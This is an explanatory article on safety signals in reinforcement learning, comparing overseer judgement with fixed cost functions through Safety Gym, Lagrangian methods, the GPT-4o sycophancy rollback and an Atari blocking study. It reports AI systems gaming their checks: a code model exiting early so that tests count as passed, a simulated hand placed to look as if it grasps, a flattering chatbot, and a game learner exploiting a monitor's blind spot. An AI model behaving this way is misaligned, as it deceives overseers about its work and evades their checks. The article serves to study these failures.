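# Expert judgement of danger as the safety signal in training, compared with a fixed external criterion

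## Two ways to tell a learning system what is dangerous

A safety signal is the information a learning system receives during training about which of its actions are dangerous. Engineers supply it in two main ways: they write a rule before training starts, such as one that counts a robot's collisions, or they have an overseer watch the system as it learns and point out unsafe actions. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another AI system, and researchers have used overseers in work on video games, cars and chatbots. Either way, the system learns to avoid whatever the signal marks as dangerous, so errors in the signal become errors in its behaviour. Anyone can read a written rule and look for what it leaves out, but checking an overseer requires a standard to compare its judgements with, and it is often unclear what that standard should be.

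### Reward, cost and a limit on cost

At each moment, a robot that delivers food and dishes in a kitchen is in some state s (where it stands, what it holds, where the people are) and takes some action a. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s.

One way to get a policy is imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot through a few hundred deliveries and the training program fits a policy that does what the person did. This fails for behaviour that people cannot easily demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

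Reinforcement learning does without demonstrations. The robot tries things and receives a number, the reward, after each step, and the training program makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected total, or return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is an average over many runs, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

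Suppose the robot earns 10 points per delivery, whether or not it hits people's feet on the way. The designer could subtract a penalty for each collision, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right size beforehand from the safety requirement. A penalty that is too small lets the robot learn unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may stop it from learning anything.

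The constrained Markov decision process keeps danger in a separate account. In words: collect as much reward as possible, provided that the expected total of danger stays within a limit. ("Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form. A cost function c(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action, higher when it is more dangerous. J_c(π) is the expected cumulative cost, which adds up costs the way the return adds up rewards, and d is the limit:

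maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

If c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, each run is one delivery, and γ is 1, then d = 0.1 allows an average of one collision in ten deliveries. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) uses the strictest version, in which c is 0 or 1, the limit d is 0, and a run ends at the first unsafe state. Many training programs meet a limit by raising or lowering a penalty during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares this to raising a driver's fine until collisions are rare enough.

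### Harm, written cost and judged danger

The kitchen robot could be given a distance rule that assigns a cost of 1 at every step in which any part of the robot is within 50 centimetres of a person. Separately, an overseer could watch the kitchen on a screen, through a camera over the sink, and press a button marked "unsafe". Either signal can miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

| Signal | Miss | False alarm |
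| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance rule | The robot leaves a hot pan at the edge of the counter, with nobody within 50 cm. Cost: 0 | A person reaches out and takes a cup from the robot, which is standing still. Cost: 1 |
| Overseer | The robot pushes the pantry door into someone standing behind it. Verdict: safe | The robot lifts a pan from a burner that has been off for an hour. Verdict: unsafe |

The word "unsafe" can easily refer to three different things here. Harm is an event in the world, such as the burn when a child pulls the pan down. The written cost is the number that the rule returns, which for the pan is zero whatever happens to the child. Judged danger is the overseer's verdict, which depends on what the overseer could see and thought mattered. Danger itself depends on what could happen, so the pan at the edge is dangerous even on days when nobody touches it. Safety engineers, as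 Ray and colleagues explain, therefore try to keep a system out of hazards, meaning the circumstances that lead to harm. Injury counts are good evidence about hazards, but they come late, and a bad policy can look fine after a lucky month.

The distance rule misses the pan because it has no term for temperature. Adding one would help with pans but not with objects that are dangerous for other reasons. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that an empty cup and a cup of water call for different motions near electronics, though they have the same shape and position. It also reports 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a safety system called CORE, in which the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place. The robot respected the boundary when it was correct. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic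 Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) puts the hot stove in a simulated kitchen and compares a path that only avoids collisions with one that also accounts for risk. It uses a human reference for where the risk lies, so judged danger is the standard here.

The overseer misses the danger for a different reason, which is that the camera does not show what is behind the door. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested essentially the hot-pan case on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from going above 72 °C. An infrared camera supplied the safe and unsafe labels for training. They built two safety filters, programs that take over from the robot's ordinary policy when they predict a failure. The filter with both infrared and colour images lifted the pan in time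 in all 20 trials. The filter with colour images alone failed to do so 85% of the time, although its training labels were correct. In another test, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in a violation.

The same team's second task resembles the pantry door. The arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice, and the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened for only one movement. Learned classifiers made these errors, but a person watching a colour screen lacks the same information.

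Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) measure the size of such errors in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let G be the total reward that a run actually earned and G_obs the total that an evaluator would expect from the part they saw. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). If a delivery is worth 10 points and the blow from the pantry door is worth −100, then G is −90, G_obs is 10, and the overestimation is 100. A miss is thus a large overestimation, and a false alarm is an underestimation. Lang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of human feedback, that training on what looks good can push a policy toward behaviour that only looks good. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only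 appeared to be grasping it. The engineers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

An overseer's judgement that a system is dangerous sometimes expresses unease rather than a prediction of injury. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, observe that a robot can feel unsafe without causing a hazard, for example because its user cannot predict how it will respond to a command. That unease is a false alarm if the goal is fewer injuries, but it is the right thing to measure if the goal is a robot that people will accept in their kitchen.

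### Why people use overseers

An overseer can miss a lot, and for collisions and excessive force a written rule is often the safer choice. Sinha and colleagues attribute decades of progress to the precise definition of physical safety as the avoidance of a set of physical states. But they call it infeasible to list everything else a household robot should not do, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with the example of a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box, because its objective mentioned only the box.

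People can often recognise what they cannot specify. Christiano and colleagues ask what reward function, computed from a robot's sensors, would describe a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, which a person can judge by looking. In the same project, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which it describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". In less than an hour, an evaluator answered about 900 questions on which of two video clips looked more like a backflip. Writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. A backflip is a goal, but the same reasoning applies to dangers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies it to spills. Engineers usually encode a forbidden region as a distance, which works for collisions but poorly for liquid or loose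 sweets, so the researchers train a classifier on images labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

Their work also shows a weakness in the argument from recognition. When a robot yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets fall out. A person recognises the spill but may not recognise the point of no return, which Nakamura and colleagues compute from predicted futures. An overseer who has to block an action before it does damage, as people have done for programs playing Atari games, needs to recognise that point, which is harder than recognising the damage itself.

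### When the judgement is made, and what checks it

A fixed cost function is human judgement too, so it would be a mistake to call it objective and the overseer subjective. Somebody chose the 50 centimetres and decided to count people but not the cat. Ray and colleagues call the limit d "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person picks before training. The two approaches differ in when the judgement is made, whether it can change, and whether anything independent checks it.

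The designer of the distance rule decides what counts as dangerous before seeing what the robot will do, and so cannot respond to the pan. But the rule applies the same standard to the first delivery and the ten-thousandth, anyone can inspect it, and a second person with a tape measure should get the same count. The overseer sees the behaviour before judging it, and so may catch a danger that nobody had thought of. But the overseer can also tire or get used to near misses, and then label the same swing of the arm unsafe on Monday and safe on Friday. The labels alone don't show whether the overseer's standard or the robot has changed.

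Engineers can combine the two by learning the cost function from an overseer's labels. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) do this in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* because a complete cost function for driving would have to cover every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and vary between people, but their proof assumes that the evaluator bases the labels on an underlying true cost function. It shows that, with sufficient feedback, a policy that is safe by the learned cost is also safe by the true one. In the kitchen, though, the "true cost" is the overseer's standard, including the blind spot behind the pantry door. The proof assumes that this standard tracks injuries, and the guarantee extends to injuries only as far as that is true.

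Researchers can avoid the problem in a toy world. Leike and colleagues built small grid puzzles in which the agent receives a visible reward while the researchers keep score with a hidden performance function. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, doesn't reduce the visible reward but lowers the hidden score by 10 points. They add that outside such puzzles, the designer doesn't have access to the hidden function either. In a real kitchen, there are only partial substitutes, such as a thermometer, a pressure sensor on the door or a log of injuries. Each of these is an external criterion, a test of safety that someone fixes independently of the overseer's judgements during training.

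### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when it measures a system's safety using the same judgements, or the same judge, that trained the system. Let j(s, a) be the overseer's verdict on action a in state s, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Training teaches the robot to avoid actions with j = 1, and a circular evaluation then reports how often the trained robot still takes them. The overseer never flags what happens behind the pantry door, so training does not discourage it and the evaluation does not count it. Suppose that a pressure sensor on the door, used as the external criterion, records 12 blows during 1,000 deliveries. If the overseer flags none of those deliveries, the circular evaluation reports 0 unsafe actions.

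Rating new footage does not fix this problem if the rater is the same overseer or a model that has learned to imitate the overseer. A second person watching the same screen may catch mistakes the first made from fatigue, but cannot see behind a closed door either.

In research on search engines, language models now often decide which documents are relevant to a query, and *Judging the Judges* (2025) lists circular evaluation among the risks of this practice. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues measured it in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). They took the entries to a search competition, used an AI judge to reorder each system's results, and scored the reordered results with both that judge and human assessors. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with people. The judge and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of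 pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. The reordering did improve results according to the human ratings, so using the judge inside the systems was a good idea, and the fault lay entirely in also using it to score them.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, argues that recognising a dangerous action is a different task from writing a rule against it. A reviewer can flag that pushing a box was dangerous without being able to explain that the danger depends on the direction of the push. This is a reply to the related worry that an overseer is pointless because anyone who can identify dangerous actions could write down the rule instead. Gallego let language models play grid puzzles with a single bit of warning per step and then write rules for themselves from the experience. They usually found safe behaviour within 5 to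 15 attempts. When half of all harmless steps also drew a warning, their hidden safety score fell by 15% on average and by 59% in the worst puzzle.

But the warnings in that experiment came from the hidden score itself, and the noise added only false alarms, so every dangerous step still produced a warning. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a learner can cope with an overseer who warns too often, but it leaves open what happens when the overseer fails to see some dangers.

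A written cost function can share part of this problem. If the robot trains on the distance rule and its makers report only violations of that rule, neither the training nor the report accounts for the hot pan. The difference is that someone else can measure the distances again, and anyone who reads the rule can see that it leaves out the hot pan.

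## Fixed cost functions and measured tests

After a designer writes a cost function and chooses a limit, the training program still has to find a penalty for cost that keeps the robot within the limit. It can do this by measurement, without anyone watching the robot.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method merges reward and cost into one score:

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ works as a price, in reward points per unit of cost. The program alternates between two steps: it improves the policy at the current price, then measures the policy's average cost and changes the price. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the usual rule for the second step:

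new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. When the measured cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when it is below, λ falls, though never below zero.

Suppose the limit for the kitchen robot is 0.1 collisions per delivery, and the robot has only two policies. If it hurries, it completes every delivery and averages 10 points and 0.5 collisions per delivery. If it waits for people to pass, it runs out of time on three deliveries in ten, so it averages 7 points per delivery, with 0.05 collisions. Let α be 10 and let λ start at 0. The scores below don't include the term λd because it is the same for both policies.

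| Round | λ | Score for hurrying | Score for waiting | Robot's choice | Collisions per delivery | Next λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | hurry | 0.5 | 0 + 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | hurry | 0.5 | 4 + 10 × 0.4 = 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | wait | 0.05 | 8 − 10 × 0.05 = 7.5 |

The robot scores more by hurrying when the penalty λ is 4 points per collision, but more by waiting when λ is 8. Each round of waiting then lowers λ by 0.5. When λ reaches 6.5, hurrying scores 6.75 and waiting scores 6.675, so the robot hurries again and λ jumps to 10.5. From then on, it hurries in one round out of nine. Its average over nine rounds is exactly 0.1 collisions per delivery, which meets the limit, although in the round when it hurries it hits people at five times the permitted rate.

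Real programs change a policy gradually instead of switching between two, but they also overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, liken the usual rule to integral control, in which a controller responds to the running total of past errors. They add a response to the current error and another to its rate of change, which damps the swings. The problem persists, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for it but leaves tests on real robots to future work. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the learner may break the limit early on if λ starts too low, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too high.

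Achiam and colleagues' method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates λ from scratch at each update. It searches for the best policy that is close to the old one and predicted to stay within the limit. If no nearby policy qualifies, it ignores reward for that update and only lowers the cost. In tests on simulated robots, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian-type method often corrected too much or too little. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian-type method looked safe until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply, faster than λ could adjust. A fixed penalty did worse than either method on the same task. A penalty of 1 led to massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

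### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 so that researchers could compare such methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot moves across a floor with a new layout of goals and dangers for each run. The robot is a simple point that turns and moves forward, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged machine named Doggo. Its task is to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Some dangers are areas of floor, called hazards, that the robot should not enter. Others are fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and, in the button task, the wrong buttons. The three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels combine to make 18 test environments.

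The cost is 1 at any step in which the robot does something forbidden, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per run of 1,000 steps. They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that receive no information about cost, with a Lagrangian version of each and with CPO. They trained each method three times in each environment. The table shows averages over all 18 environments as percentages of PPO's result.

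| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the cost limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although plain PPO had learned to walk and reach its goals. CPO kept most of the reward, but more than half of the excess cost remained.

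This contradicted the 2017 result, and Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures, which the 2017 experiments had mostly used to assign costs before the robot reached a danger, so they did not test quite the same method. Even so, the episode shows that a written cost function lets a later study apply the same kind of count to an earlier method without asking its inventors what they consider safe.

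### Newer benchmarks

Safety Gym relied on a software package that its makers stopped updating after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium* and added new robots, richer camera images and tasks for several robots at once. They also published their own versions of 16 training methods. In tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost and 45% lower reward than PPO.

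Their comparison with older code is less encouraging. FOCOPS, a method trained on a task in which a car presses buttons, incurred 1.2 times the permitted cost in their version and six times the permitted cost in the original. The rule for counting cost did not cause this gap. A safety score therefore describes a particular implementation, and only loosely the method it is meant to implement.

Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark along the same lines, trained each method 20 times on eight tasks to see how many runs a fair comparison needs. With three runs, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score. With five it was 22%, and further runs helped little. On two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, so they suggested a narrower margin than all 20 did. Ray and colleagues used three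 runs, although averaging over 18 environments makes their overall figures steadier than those for any single environment.

CRAX tests seven methods that take account of cost, each on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of the 24 settings but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. A method called P3O had the highest reward in eight but stayed within the limit in 71%. Which one is better depends on how much harm a violation does in the world, which the benchmark cannot measure. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the robots camera images instead of exact measurements, no method, including plain PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. The cost still came from the simulator, which has exact positions for every object.

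The limit of 25 is somewhat suspect because it applies to the average cost across runs. A robot that is safe in 39 runs and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard satisfies it. *Saute RL* (2022) reports a measured example from a task in which a car drives to a goal. A Lagrangian method with the improved controller had an average cost of about 14, but the worst 1% of its runs had costs of 83 or more.

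Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a cost limit above zero suits wear or battery use, where a little is acceptable, but does not match the aim when each unit of cost is a collision with a person. They set the limit to zero and measured the share of runs without any violation. Their method reached 98% or more on the three easier tasks, and between 66% and 79% on the four harder ones. Another method reached 88% on one of the harder tasks, but it was useless there because its reward was negative. No method came close to perfect safety on the hard tasks.

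A limit of zero also means the Lagrangian rule can raise λ but never lower it, because measured cost cannot fall below zero. The result therefore depends heavily on λ's initial value. Yet relaxing the limit to 15 brought little benefit. On the easier tasks, the older methods incurred much of the allowed cost but gained hardly any more reward.

Researchers have also tried to prevent violations directly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts a safety filter between the policy and the robot during training. In Safety-Gymnasium, even an approximate filter can greatly reduce or eliminate violations, with reward at least as high as that of the usual constrained methods. Penalty methods are still used, though, and *SGPC* (2026) presents the Lagrangian method as the source of a series of algorithms.

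### What a count offers and what it omits

A count of safety violations does not depend on who is watching or how the robot learned, so researchers can use it to compare different kinds of training. They have done this in the driving simulator MetaDrive with cars that learned from human takeovers.

A fixed cost function can omit a hazard, as Safety Gym's goal task shows. The easier version of the task puts one vase on the floor and assigns no cost to hitting it. The harder version has more vases and assigns a cost to hitting them. A robot can therefore knock over the vase in the easier version and finish with a cost of zero, though the same movement would count as unsafe in the harder one. There may have been good reasons to start with a simpler task, but someone who reads only the score would not know that the vase was there.

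The cost also doesn't reflect severity. A step has a cost of 1 whether the robot brushes against a vase, drives into a gremlin, or does both. The total therefore measures how long the robot spends doing forbidden things, but not how hard it hits objects.

Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that a program can also learn the cost from human data, and that a rule against a robot striking people should carry over from one task to another. This is a good argument for keeping cost separate from reward, but it does not show that the written costs in their benchmark cover the dangers that matter. Ji and colleagues concede that Safety-Gymnasium does not fully include constraints concerning people who work alongside robots.

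### Passing a test without doing the task

An omission in a fixed criterion does little damage unless the learner finds it. Training makes this more likely because it reinforces whatever scores well. The clearest examples come from computer programming. When developers train language models to write code, they score the code with automated tests, each of which runs it on some input and checks the output. The tests are fixed in advance and applied in the same way to every answer.

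In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned, during such training, to pass the tests without writing working code. In one of its tricks, the program shut itself down before all the tests had run, and the checking software counted that as a success. The reward was the same as for a correct solution. A second language model that read the first one's written reasoning was good at spotting such tricks, so here an overseer's judgement caught what the measured test had let through. (A model can also spread a trick over several steps, which makes it harder to notice.)

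The tests still have some value. Once engineers know about an early shutdown, they can close the gap, and the repair applies to every later answer. But the test results alone give them no reason to look for one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also do well on measured tests without any trick, if the tests don't cover its faults. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, a language model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

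OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training, which uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

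Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

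OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model and judge how it behaves. Some of these testers said the model felt "slightly off". They did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good test results. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

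The withdrawal took several days. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, adjust its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy, and add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early, and to announce changes more openly. Neither account reports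 a test of whether these commitments worked.

The measurements in this episode were not independent of the training, so it is not a clear case of expert judgement winning against measurement. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings entered the reward, and OpenAI examined the same kind of rating in the A/B tests. Evaluating the model by users' approval was therefore partly circular, although different users may have done the rating. An external criterion could have been a fixed set of conversations in which a user proposes something plainly unwise, scored by how often the model goes along. The offline evaluations were closer to that kind of test, but like the distance rule with the hot pan, they failed because nobody had included the relevant danger.

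It is harder to say how far to trust the testers. They were right this time, and the public knows about their doubts because the release went badly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so nobody can work out their false alarm rate or how many good updates the company would hold back by acting on every such doubt.

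## A person who blocks catastrophic moves in Atari games

OpenAI's testers could only advise, and the company released the model anyway. In human intervention reinforcement learning, an overseer can block an action before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this method on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person did the blocking for the first few hours, and then a program trained to imitate that person took over.

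A system that learns by trial and error, starting with no knowledge, avoids a harmful action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a bad result. This is tolerable in a video game, but not in a self-driving car that could hit a pedestrian while it learns. The method therefore aims to get through training without a single catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The definition includes no formula, so the overseer decides which actions qualify. Hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe, for example, while driving too slowly would only be poor performance.

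### From the overseer to the Blocker

Training begins with a human oversight phase, which lasted 4.5 hours in these experiments. An untrained learner plays a slowed-down version of the game. At every step, the overseer sees the screen (the state s) and the learner's proposed action a. If the action is acceptable, the game carries it out. If it is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty r* in place of the usual reward. The software stores each pair (s, a) and records whether the overseer blocked the action.

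The researchers then pause the game and train the Blocker, a neural network that predicts from the screen and the proposed action whether the overseer would step in. It gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. The threshold should be low, because letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a harmless move. If the Blocker gives 0.3 to a deadly move of a kind it has rarely seen, a threshold of 0.5 lets the move through, but a threshold of 0.2 stops it, along with some harmless moves. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner has enough freedom to learn the game.

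In the last phase, Blocker oversight, the Blocker replaces the person and monitors the learner at full game speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Result under the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
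| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | The learner must choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented all of them, and the learner still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate fifty-fold, from one death every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000, but that still adds up to 100 deaths per million frames.

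The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained with. One had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time.

Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that an overseer can prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can always turn back just before it enters the zone. Losing a point would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. An overseer would have to recognise the point of no return, which these experiments did not require.

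### How the learner got past the Blocker in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that eats birdseed while a coyote chases it. Learning programs tend to discover that dying at a precise moment on Level 1 makes them repeat part of the level, where they earn more points than on the harder Level 2. The reward therefore favours a death that the overseer is there to prevent.

With the first Blocker, deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few brief spikes. But after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of a learner with no oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the rest of the game, and the Blocker presumably misclassified it as safe. The learner could find this gap without understanding the Blocker, because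 it tried moves partly at random and training reinforced deaths that were not blocked and led to a high reward.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker, and trained it again. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This suggests that careless labels can do a lot of damage even when the judgement is simple. They do not report which corrections made the difference, so it is less clear how the corrections closed the gap in the corner.

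They describe two ways of cleaning the labels: rewatching whole episodes, and picking out frames where the Blocker's output differed from the label it was trained on. The second takes little work and catches occasional slips, because a slip conflicts with many correct labels of similar frames. It would not catch a mistake that an overseer makes every time, because the Blocker would learn that mistake.

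The researchers noticed the failure because the game itself records every lost life. An evaluation that counted only the actions the Blocker judged catastrophic would have been circular and would have missed the deaths in the corner.

### Why a penalty alone was not enough

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that were penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score a learner could achieve, so a learner could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the software cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which makes the comparison weaker there. The penalised learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

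The explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned because its recent training data no longer contain examples of it. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, it collects only experience of safe play. Training on that experience changes the network until it no longer predicts that the zone is bad. The learner then goes in, receives the penalty and learns to avoid the zone again. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders applies this to a car, which would have to run over a few more people from time to time to keep its learned avoidance of them.

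To test the explanation, the researchers measured how often the Pong learner attempted catastrophic moves while the Blocker was there to stop them. They varied whether the learner was still learning and whether it chose its moves partly at random.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

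Random moves do not seem to have been the main cause, because removing them while learning continued made attempts at catastrophic actions more frequent. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, with or without random moves. The researchers also tracked the probability that a learner which had already mastered Pong would take a catastrophic action, and found that it kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

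The Blocker does not forget in this way because its own training has ended. The learner still can, so the Blocker must stay in place until the learner stops changing. The zero in the table suggests that a Pong player might not need a Blocker once its behaviour is fixed, but the catastrophe in Pong is very simple.

### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour, C, with a short formula:

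C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to go through for each catastrophic one. For Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio ρ was low only because the untrained learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. Once it had learned to stay away, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching without a break. Training a Blocker for the dangers that remain therefore takes more human time the better the learner already behaves.

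Rare dangers cause the same difficulty. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off a ledge, and a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this would take a year or more. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

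Blocking can hide dangers from the overseer, as it did in Space Invaders. The player starts on the left side of the screen. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went near the other two. The overseer therefore could not label shots at those barriers, and the researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. This is easy in a game but not in a task like driving, where an instructor cannot start a lesson in the middle of a skid.

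A three-page version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) covers Pong and Space Invaders but not Road Runner. It reports that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours and that overseeing all 5 million frames would have taken 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours, so the two figures may be based on different ways of counting frames. By either estimate, the Blocker saved most of the work in the games where it succeeded.

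### What the overseers' judgement was checked against

Two of the four authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, acted as the overseers, and the team had decided beforehand what would count as a catastrophe in each game. The method defines a catastrophe as whatever the overseer finds unacceptable, but in these experiments the overseers applied rules they already knew and that anyone could check, such as whether a paddle is near the bottom of the screen or whether the bird has lost a life.

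This made the experiments easy to evaluate, since an external count existed for every game. They tested whether a neural network can imitate a clear judgement well enough to replace the person who made it, and it could for two simple dangers but only partly for a more varied one. Because the person's judgement of danger was right by definition, apart from slips, the experiments could not test whether such judgement is right.

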